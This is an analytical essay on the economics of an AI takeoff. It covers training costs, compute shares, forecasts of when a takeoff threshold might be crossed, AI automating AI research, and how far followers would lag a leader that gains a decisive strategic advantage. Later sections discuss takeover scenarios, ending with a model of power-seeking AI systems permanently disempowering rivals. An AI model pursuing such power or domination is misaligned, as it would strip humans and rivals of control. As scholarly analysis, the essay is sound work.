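The model's main weakness is that it describes what developers have chosen to spend. A government or an oil company that has never trained a large model doesn't appear in the data, but it might find $10 billion quickly if it saw frontier AI as a matter of survival. Several actors could also pool their budgets. Both would make the number of actors able to train an expensive frontier model larger than the table implies, though the shortage of chips and experienced staff would make it smaller.

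### High fixed costs and new entrants

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several. A developer pays for training once, however many customers it has, and serving one more customer costs little. The developer with the most customers therefore has the lowest cost per customer and can charge less than anyone else. One model can also serve many industries, so a developer that leads in one has an advantage in others. If only production costs mattered, it would be wasteful for two companies to train models that do the same thing.

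The strength of this effect depends on how research costs compare with the cost of serving customers. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and development and serving customers. If each costs $1 per unit of service, OpenAI's average cost is $2. A rival with the same total research costs and half the customers would pay $2 for research and $1 for serving, or 50% more per unit. A rival with a tenth of the customers would pay $10 plus $1, or $11. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek described the cost of serving as very low, which would make the gap wider. Reasoning models have since raised that cost, which helps smaller rivals a little because every company has to pay it.

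Vipra and Korinek predicted that there would be one or a few producers of the leading models and intense competition among producers of less advanced models, for which older chips and less experienced engineers are good enough. They thought computing costs in 2023 were too low to keep rivals out for long and expected the real barrier to come with larger models.

OpenAI's GPT-4 initially had a clear lead, but Korinek and Vipra reported in their 2024 revision that 16 developers had passed the original version within about 20 months. The original GPT-4 was becoming an outdated benchmark by then, but the leading models were also close to one another. When users compared answers, OpenAI's best model would beat Google's about 55% of the time and fourth-placed Anthropic's about 58% of the time.

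The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted nine developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also found that the number of developers with a model offering the best performance available at its price rose from two to eight in three years. Most drop out of that group within months.

Much of this fits Vipra and Korinek's 2023 prediction. They expected competition among cheap models of middling ability, and a developer can be among the OECD's eight with such a model. The evidence against their prediction is the close race among the best models, which they did not foresee.

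That race might not last, because it leaves little money to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra noted reports that prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. When products are nearly interchangeable, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to that cost, and nobody recovers the fixed cost of training. Developers can continue only while investors or a parent company make up the difference. If that funding ends as training gets more expensive, some will leave or turn to other business, and SpaceX's move into renting could be an early example. The arrival of new developers while funding is generous is therefore weak evidence about how many will remain when a training run costs ten times as much.

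### What limits the leaders

The leaders are also limited, first by the number of chips in the world. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 38% of the reference total of 16 million, or about half if chips take six months rather than three to go into service. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. A group that grows faster than the whole must eventually run out of room:

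years left = ln(final share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(group's growth ÷ world's growth)

In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing capacity. They quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples, so their share reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. More recently, the world's capacity has grown 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If it kept growing at that rate and the two companies still quadrupled theirs each year, they would reach 80% in a little over three years.

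After that, the leaders can add computing only as fast as the world makes chips. Performance per dollar improves about 1.49-fold a year, so fourfold annual growth in computing would require spending on chips and data centres to rise about 2.7-fold (4 ÷ 1.49) every year. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, the figure Epoch AI suggests, spending would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, almost a fifth of current annual world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise the leaders' computing will grow more slowly, but it will still grow because even constant spending adds chips.

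This could help or hurt other developers. One with 1% of the world's chips could keep growing after the leaders had run out of room, but the leaders could reach that point by outbidding smaller developers. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. The larger the leaders' shares, the fewer developers can match them. Nine developers could each have 11% of the world's computing, OpenAI's present share, but if two had 40% each, only 20% would be left for everyone else.

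Electricity sets a similar limit. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than ten in 2027. If OpenAI had 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and its capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would need 75 by the end of 2029. In 2025 Epoch AI expected the world's AI data centres to have a total capacity of about 100 gigawatts in 2030. Sites that already have a large grid connection, permits and equipment are much harder to find than land. Anthropic has spread one project over five sites to get enough capacity quickly.

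Leading developers can raise more money than their profits suggest, but the way they raise it favours those with powerful suppliers. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's plans. Lenders had arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chip designer Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, promises to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google makes a similar promise to cover the rent on the data centres.

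Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Part of that difference is because the supported lenders are also repaid first, so Broadcom's promise saves at most $660 million a year on the $24 billion borrowed at the lower rate. The saving is useful but not decisive, and some investors were willing to lend to Anthropic without any guarantee.

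Export controls apply to the second stage, the supply of chips, and are easier to enforce because so few companies sell them. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for AI graphics chips in 2023, according to the OECD. Three companies hold 63% of the cloud market, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. A government with authority over those companies could restrict renting chips as well as buying them.

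CNAS expected developers limited to older chips to pay roughly ten times as much for training. In the budget model, this is a price increase for China alone, and it would leave between a tenth and a third of the Chinese developers that could otherwise afford a given run. If there were ten such developers, one to three would remain. A government could keep at least one developer training frontier models by paying the difference.

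## Where a takeoff threshold might lie on the cost curve

The difference that government would have to pay depends on where the takeoff threshold lies. The argument for few actors assumes that the threshold lies further along the curve developers are already on, so that enough spending on known methods will reach it. A forecaster who accepts this needs to estimate only the compute required, and several people have tried to do so.

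### Estimates from the human brain

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate where such a threshold lies. Amodei and the AI researcher Paul Christiano were technical advisers. The paper deals with transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. This may be a more demanding target than a takeoff threshold, since AI could speed up its own development before it transforms everything else.

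Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, and worked out what it would take to train a neural network of that size:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in a subjective second, which is the time it takes to do one second's worth of human thinking. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴ in the central estimate, and K·P^α is the number of training examples a model with P parameters needs. H, the horizon length, is how many subjective seconds of work it takes to find out whether the model did well on one example.

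The horizon length, H, was the largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run long projects might have to wait years for it. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so her median requirement ranged from 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones. Even the lower figure implies 10¹⁵ subjective seconds of training, or about 30 million years of experience.

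Of the three other anchors, the lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, that is about 10²⁴ FLOP before any adjustment, and GPT-4 passed it in 2023 without setting off a takeoff. The genome anchor assumes the model needs about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since they first appeared, which comes to more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Cotra gave the neural-network estimates 65% of the weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were too low.

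To get a date, she projected how much effective compute a developer could afford each year. She assumed that spending on a single training run could rise to 1% of the largest economy's GDP, or about $300 billion for the United States today. The median date at which a developer could afford the required compute was around 2053.

That date now looks much too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly good, but she expected methods to improve about 30% a year and they improved about 200%. Her 30% figure came mainly from one study of image classifiers, and she had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, not 3.6-fold as expected. Growing from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to a requirement of 10³⁶ would take 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at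 the actual one.

If the faster growth has continued, the largest runs of mid-2026 were worth about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020's methods. That makes it possible to put rough prices on these requirements, assuming that such a run costs $1.75 billion, as the cost trend implies, and that the price of a fixed level falls 4.2-fold a year:

| Requirement (FLOP with 2020's methods) | Where the figure comes from | Price in mid-2026 | When the price falls to $10 billion |
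|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | Cotra, median for short horizons | $35 billion | 2027 |
| 10³⁶ | Davidson, best guess | $3.5 quadrillion | 2035 |
| 10³⁸ | Cotra, median for long horizons | $350 quadrillion | 2038 |

The requirements differ by a factor of ten million, but the dates differ by only 11 years, so a forecast of this kind can give a reasonable date but almost no idea of the price. The price matters more for the number of actors, because several companies could pay $35 billion today, while $3.5 quadrillion is more than the whole world could pay.

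### From partial to full automation

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) accounts for the help AI systems give to research before they can do all of it, which Cotra's model did not. Takeoff begins when AI can readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, and ends when it can do 100%. Davidson's model has two main inputs. The first is the training compute required for full automation, with a best guess of 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020's methods. The second is how many times more effective compute full automation needs than 20% automation, with a best guess of 10,000.

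Within this gap, AI systems speed up work on chips and methods, and their usefulness attracts more investment. Developers therefore cross the gap sooner than past trends would suggest, and Davidson's median estimate is about three years. The median date for full automation was 2043, but according to Astral Codex Ten, putting the measured growth rates into the model moves it to 2030.

The price of full automation depends heavily on the size of the gap. Suppose a $1.75 billion run had just produced a model at the 20% mark. With a gap of 10,000, a model capable of full automation would cost $17.5 trillion on the same day, and the price would take about five years to fall to $10 billion. With a gap of 100, it would cost $175 billion and fall to $10 billion in two years. These intervals exclude any speed-up from AI, which would shorten both.

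Much lower settings than Davidson's fit recent events better. With a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a gap of 100 and twice the default returns to software research, AI does 32% of AI research tasks in the model in 2026, and runaway growth follows in 2028. The largest training runs have probably passed that requirement already. The agreement is only suggestive, since nobody measures the share of automated tasks as the model defines it.

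### Recent estimates

Another way to place the threshold on the known curve is by the length of task that models can complete. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters on the AI Futures team guessed that serious self-improvement would need AI that can handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that task length doubles about every four months, and cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, could work for at least 16 hours.

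Going from 16 hours to three working weeks takes about three doublings, and going to three working months takes about five. That would put the threshold between April and December 2027, when the largest training run will cost between $5 billion and $11 billion if the cost trend holds. This method failed badly in 2024, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, so a model might need a much higher score to work on its own for weeks.

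Deutsche Bank published a much larger figure in October 2026. It assumed that training an AI system with general human-level ability would take 10³⁰ FLOP. Finishing in four months would require 7.8 million of Nvidia's newest chips, 26 gigawatts of power and about $900 billion of hardware, according to Sina's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026).

The $900 billion is the capital cost, not the price of one run. The bank expected that by 2030 the hardware would cost perhaps $200 billion and a single run about $20 billion. At the same one-to-ten ratio, a run today would cost about $90 billion. Scaling Epoch AI's figure of $2.8 billion for four months at a one-gigawatt site up to 26 gigawatts gives a similar result, $73 billion.

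Two assumptions in the estimate could change the answer a lot. First, each chip would have to perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 12 times the peak speed of an H100, so the bank is probably counting low-precision arithmetic. A run that needed higher precision would cost more. Second, the projected price falls from $900 billion to $200 billion in four years, or about 1.46-fold a year. Better chips alone could explain that fall, so the estimate may leave out improvements in methods. If methods also improved 2.8-fold a year, the $20 billion run of 2030 would cost about $330 million.

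The requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP is an assumption, but if it holds, one company could soon afford the hardware. Today the hardware would cost more than the combined 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which Sina puts at nearly $800 billion. By 2030 it would cost less than the $205 billion that Alphabet alone may spend this year, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*.

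### Chimpanzees and humans

All these estimates assume that a takeoff needs a lot more of what developers already have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that a small change to a mind can have enormous results. His main example is from evolution, where a human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and is made of much the same kinds of cell. Yet humans have built cities and gone to the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks and stones as tools. Someone who knew only how other apes' abilities varied with brain size would not have predicted that difference.

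Yudkowsky also argued that human evolution shows no sign of steeply diminishing returns, because successive improvements to the brain did not take longer and longer to evolve. An AI that could redesign itself might therefore get a large return from each round of improvement.

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is more worrying if brain size is anything like model size. A model 3.5 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much data, takes about 12 times the compute. Frontier training compute grows that much in about a year and a half. If the next 12-fold increase brought a gain in capability like the one from chimpanzee to human, the developer that made it would cross the takeoff threshold for the price of an ordinary new model.

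In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees' ancestors for the abilities that make humans powerful, such as science and engineering, because being slightly better at them brought little benefit. When conditions changed and these abilities became useful, humans improved quickly because many easy gains remained. AI developers try to make every model useful at valuable work, so they should pick up such gains as they go.

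Christiano also argued on economic grounds that before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the world, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse but still extremely valuable. People will invest heavily in it, and the world will already be changing fast when the better system arrives. He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

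The economist Robin Hanson argued against a sudden jump in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He thought that progress in most fields comes from many small innovations spread across many teams, so one team rarely gains a decisive advantage from a single insight. He attributed much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to culture, which lets people build on what others have learned. Current AI models learn from much of human writing, so they may already have most of this benefit.

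The cultural explanation doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's argument, however. If a modest change in the brain allowed culture to accumulate, that change still had an enormous effect. An AI system might cross a similar threshold when it becomes able to check its own research and build on the results without help.

Events since 2020 favour Christiano and Hanson. Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's method partly because he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, but Astral Codex Ten finds that no such change has occurred. Reasoning models changed the rate of progress when they arrived in 2024, but the immediate gain was less than a year's progress at the earlier rate. Investment has also come early, as Christiano predicted. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's strategy chief, described AI that improves AI as an increasingly important reason for the industry's spending, and admitted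 that revenue does not yet support that spending.

But a smooth record so far is limited evidence about a threshold that nobody has crossed. Good ideas can also go unused for years. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recounts an argument by Anthropic's Sholto Douglas that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because others had already worked out important parts of it. This fits Hanson's picture of innovation as a combination of many people's work. It also suggests that AI systems able to search existing ideas tirelessly might find another improvement of that size, perhaps cheaply.

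### A threshold made of research

Cotra's anchors and Yudkowsky's example both concern what a single mind can do. A takeoff could instead depend on how much research a whole organisation can automate, so two developers with the same model might be on opposite sides of the threshold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses this as a condition on feedback. Better methods affect the search for further methods in two ways. They usually make new ideas harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Progress keeps accelerating without any extra people or training compute if

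e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Each e is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. e₁ is the direct effect of existing methods on the discovery of new ones, e₂ is the effect of AI capability on discovery, and e₃ is the effect of methods on capability. Even with full automation, the sum may not exceed 1.

For a takeoff, the paper estimates that each additional point on the ECI would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the actual gain seems to have been about 9%. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, research productivity would have to grow about sevenfold a year, but it has been growing a little over threefold. A note for METR (2026) by two of the same researchers calls this calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The paper also notes that the gain per point has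 been rising.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for an infectious disease. If each improvement leads to R further improvements of the same size in the next development cycle, the effects die away when R is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. At R = 0.5, a steady stream of outside improvements produces

1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2

times as much progress as it would alone. A developer could therefore double its pace without a takeoff. At R = 1.1, the effect of one improvement is only a third larger after three cycles, so a developer could have crossed the threshold without noticing.

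Spending more may not get a developer past the threshold. In the simplest version of the model, a more productive research operation makes faster progress, but its R stays the same. A rich developer with R at 0.9 could therefore progress very quickly without starting a takeoff, while a poorer one with R at 1.1 slowly started one. Money would help a developer cross the threshold only if it raised R, for example by paying for larger experiments that let AI researchers test more of their ideas.

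### Experiments as a bottleneck

Whether AI labour can make up for a lack of chips depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra researchers without extra chips are useless. Above 1, plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce chips. If labour and experiment compute start out equally important, and the amount of compute stays fixed, the pace of research changes as follows:

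| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 | 4.3-fold | 270-fold |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is 0.5, even unlimited AI labour could only double the pace of AI research. An actor would then need far more chips to achieve a takeoff, however good its model was. If the elasticity is 2, a developer with a strong model might achieve a takeoff with a modest number of chips.

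Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute replace each other easily in their basic model, but hardly at all in a second model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. Data on four companies over ten years cannot settle which model is right, especially as none of the companies had much AI labour in that period.

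An experiment at Anthropic shows why large tests might matter. The company gave teams of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But their solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. A developer with only enough chips for small experiments could produce many such findings without knowing which would work at scale.

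### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its own software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported getting about four times as much done with AI as without it.

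Claude has also become very good at experiments with a clear goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Choosing what to investigate is still mainly a human job, and the evidence on it is weaker. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 research sessions in which a person had made a poor choice, and asked its models what they would have done at that point. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. According to Patel, Claude "led" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

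Spending at OpenAI has risen just as steeply. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher there used about $600 of coding agents a day in late August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of users increased their use from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 a day over the summer. At $7,000 a day each, agents for 1,000 researchers would cost about $2.6 billion a year.

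The best evidence on the overall effect is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate drops to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from other developers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Most of the measurements involve tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate progress on judgement.

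Doubling overall progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Training compute also contributes to progress, and its growth has not sped up, so Cotra estimates that methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, the labour required increases with the square of that speedup, to four to nine times as much. New ideas have also become harder to find since the acceleration began, so she settles on about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. If the elasticity is below 1, the required increase is larger.

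None of this shows that Anthropic has crossed the takeoff threshold. The company's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires a doubling of the fastest earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. But with a reproduction number of 0.5, progress could double and then stay at the new pace, which would not be a takeoff because the acceleration would not keep growing.

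Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR's finding is weak evidence against a bottleneck that would appear only with much more AI labour. In the table above, a tenfold increase in labour helps at every elasticity, and the results differ greatly between elasticities only at larger increases.

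### The price of entry

Anthropic's spending suggests roughly what research costs at the scale that produced this acceleration. In 2025, about 60% of the computing it used for research and customers went to research. If research now accounts for 40–60% of its computing bill of nearly $40 billion a year, it costs $16–24 billion a year, about ten times as much as the largest training run.

The different views of the threshold lead to very different bills:

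| View of the threshold | What an actor has to pay for | Rough price | What changes the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A further point on the known curve | One very large training run | $5–11 billion in 2027 from task length, or $90 billion now and $20 billion in 2030 from Deutsche Bank's assumptions | Better chips and methods lower it about 4.2-fold a year |
| A jump from a small change | A discovery and perhaps an ordinary training run | Possibly less than today's $1.75 billion | It drops suddenly if the discovery leaks |
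| A gradual approach with heavy investment | Keeping up with the largest spenders | Close to the leaders' full budgets | It rises with those budgets until the leaders cross |
| Enough automated research | A strong model, AI labour and experiments | $16–24 billion a year at Anthropic's scale | Scarce chips keep it high if labour can't replace them |

The evidence from Anthropic fits the last two rows best. AI research sped up there as models improved step by step, with no single model or discovery marking the change, while the company was spending tens of billions of dollars a year. That partly supports the assumption that the threshold lies further along the same curve, because known methods and more spending have led at least this far. But the curve would then have to measure the cost of a whole research programme, and Deutsche Bank's $20 billion figure for a single run would leave out most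 of that cost.

Whether AI labour can replace experiments also affects how much a stolen or downloaded model is worth to a follower. The labour might be cheap. At about $22 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's safety experiment, a thousand agents working all year would cost about $200 million. But the follower would still need chips for experiments, and running them at the leader's scale would cost billions. If labour can replace most of those experiments, the follower could be dangerous with a small fraction of the leader's budget; otherwise it would be far behind even with the same model.

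Developers have the figures that would narrow this range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks them to publish how fast their methods improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, publishing the evidence would lower the cost of entry as well as making it easier to estimate.

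## How many actors would reach the threshold, and how far apart

The actors that matter are those that cross the takeoff threshold before the first to cross gains a decisive advantage. After that, the others can no longer stop it from doing what it wants. Chips and methods keep improving, so almost any developer that keeps trying will cross eventually, and even if we knew the exact price of crossing, we would not know how many will cross in time.

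The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 to mean a lead large enough for "complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favour racing to build advanced AI usually describe something milder, such as Amodei's "robust military superiority". A leader would gain this milder advantage sooner, leaving its rivals less time to reach the threshold.

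### How long a follower takes

The interval between the three invented developers depended only on the ratio of their budgets and how fast prices fell. The same rule works for effective compute. If a follower has 1/k as much as the leader when the leader crosses the threshold, and its effective compute grows g-fold a year, its lag in years is

t = ln k ÷ ln g

A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute lags by about 10 months if its training compute grows 5-fold a year, as frontier training compute has, and methods improve 2.8-fold a year. Its effective compute then grows 14-fold a year (g = 14), so the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 14 = 0.87 years. If its budget is fixed, better methods and cheaper chips still give a g of about 4.2, and the lag is about 19 months.

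| Leader's advantage in effective compute | Follower's compute grows 5-fold a year | Follower's budget is fixed | Budget is fixed and no new methods reach the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| 10-fold | 10 months | 19 months | 5.8 years |
| 100-fold | 21 months | 3.2 years | 11.5 years |

The formula does not include the leader's speed after it crosses the threshold. If the leader then progressed a hundred times faster than before, it would get far more done, but the follower would still need 10 months to reach the threshold, unless some of the leader's discoveries spread.

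The rate at which methods improve is the least certain input. If they improve 10-fold a year, the 10-month lag falls to seven months. Copying also shortens lags by giving a follower more effective compute than its budget would buy, which helps explain why open models have been only four to six months behind on general benchmarks.

### Takeoffs of weeks, a year and five years

Let T be the time in years between the leader's crossing and its gaining a decisive advantage. A follower crosses in time if its lag is shorter than T, which means that k has to be smaller than gᵀ. The smallest share of the leader's effective compute that is enough is therefore 1/gᵀ:

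| Time until the leader's advantage is decisive | Share needed if the follower's compute grows 5-fold a year | Share needed if its budget is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 80% | 89% |
| One year | 7% | 24% |
| Five years | 0.0002% | 0.08% |

Epoch AI's estimates of the chips five American developers had at the end of 2025 give a rough idea of how many developers would cross the threshold and when. If effective compute were proportional to chips and grew at the faster rate for every developer, the smallest of the five, SpaceXAI, would cross about five months after OpenAI. Only Google DeepMind would cross within a month of OpenAI. Within a year, all five would have crossed, as would any Chinese developer with more than about 124,000 H100-equivalents.

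With five years, even a developer on a fixed budget would need only about 1,400 H100-equivalents at the start, which would cost perhaps $40–70 million. The growing-budget figure in that row is unrealistic because it assumes the follower's compute grows 3,000-fold.

The number of chips each developer has is a poor predictor of the order in which they would cross the threshold. Anthropic had only about two-thirds as many chips as OpenAI, yet it has been among the leaders in capability. If the takeoff lasts weeks, differences of 10 or 20% in effective compute determine who crosses in time, and nobody outside the companies can measure those differences. In that case, one or two developers would probably cross in time, but a forecaster could not say which.

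More actors could reach the threshold if takeoff is gradual. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of full automation, and so about four years after AI could do a fifth of all work. All five developers could reach the threshold in that time, along with many poorer ones.

### Bostrom's case for a single leading project

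Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the comparison between the runner-up's lag and the length of the takeoff central to this debate. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, he called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. To estimate typical lags, he looked at six technology races between great powers. For example, the runner-up was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, one month behind in putting a person into space, and 60 months behind with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads.

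Lags like these are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom concluded that two projects would almost never go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that several probably would go through a slow one together, and that either was possible in a moderate one. Six races are a small sample, and all of them required rockets, reactors or other heavy equipment. But the measured lags in AI are in the same range, towards the short end.

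A project that crosses the threshold in time may still be too far behind the leader to compete. Bostrom asked how many projects would finish the takeoff close enough together that none could dominate the rest. In his example, each project's takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Humans do most of the work for the first nine months, then the AI does most of it and reaches strong superintelligence in another three. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the faster phase, so it could dominate even though the two takeoffs overlapped for six months.

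He also thought the winning project might be small. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises the argument that a small team could finish the work if most of the necessary insights were already public. That looks less likely now that searching for new methods takes billions of dollars' worth of experiments, but it would become more plausible again if AI researchers learned to do without most of them.

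Christiano replied in a guest contribution to Grace's post that new technologies seldom let a small group dominate, because the group does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined and usually earns more by selling its technology than by hiding it. He calculated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

Anthropic's computing bill alone is now nearly $40 billion a year, so by the same reasoning it would need about a 250-fold increase. That is still enormous, but a takeoff could conceivably produce it. Christiano agreed that a very fast rise in capability would probably give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but he doubted that the rise would be so fast.

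### Months ahead or ideas ahead

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage was possible even without a sudden jump. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that at several points in the past three centuries, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. With progress 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is 0.3 to 3 years. Most of the lags in the first table fall in that range.

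A leader would have to keep its discoveries to itself to get that far ahead. In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use its own private innovations and everyone's public ones. The project with the most private innovations makes new ones fastest, so it can pull away without doing more research than the rest of the world combined. He gave a more than 30% chance that some project would be able to gain a decisive advantage, even in this gradual kind of takeoff.

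He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that in this argument he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a leader has 100 secret ideas and everyone else finds 100 a year, the leader is a year ahead. If public research speeds up tenfold, the others find 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead.

The correction makes the outcome depend on how much of the progress is private. If most of it is public, a tenfold speed-up shortens the lead a country needs and the lead it has equally, so nobody comes closer to dominance. If all projects keep all their ideas secret, their leads stay the same length in months, but each month becomes a larger advantage. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

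Another weakness of the historical comparison is that a country with older weapons, such as nuclear missiles, can still threaten a far more advanced enemy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a decisive advantage may require swiftly gaining a lead large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, which is hard to do against rivals only slightly behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He wrote that in a rapid takeoff "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because it could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

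Both could be right about the takeoff they describe. They disagree mainly about how much better an AI must be before a nuclear deterrent fails, and evidence from existing models is far from settling that.

### Attack and defence times

A paper on what it calls the "polarity problem", by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, leaves out general technological superiority and asks only whether the leader can strike in time. Its actors are power-seeking AI systems, and an attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that has not prepared a defence. The leader ends up alone if

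attack time < lag + defence time

The length of the takeoff doesn't affect the gap between rivals in this model. The model assumes that each system takes equally long to go from its creation to being able to attack or defend, so a rival that starts 10 months later is also ready 10 months later. This is compatible with Bostrom's account, in which a faster takeoff makes the leader more capable at the moment its rival is starting. The model would represent that advantage as a shorter attack time or a longer defence time.

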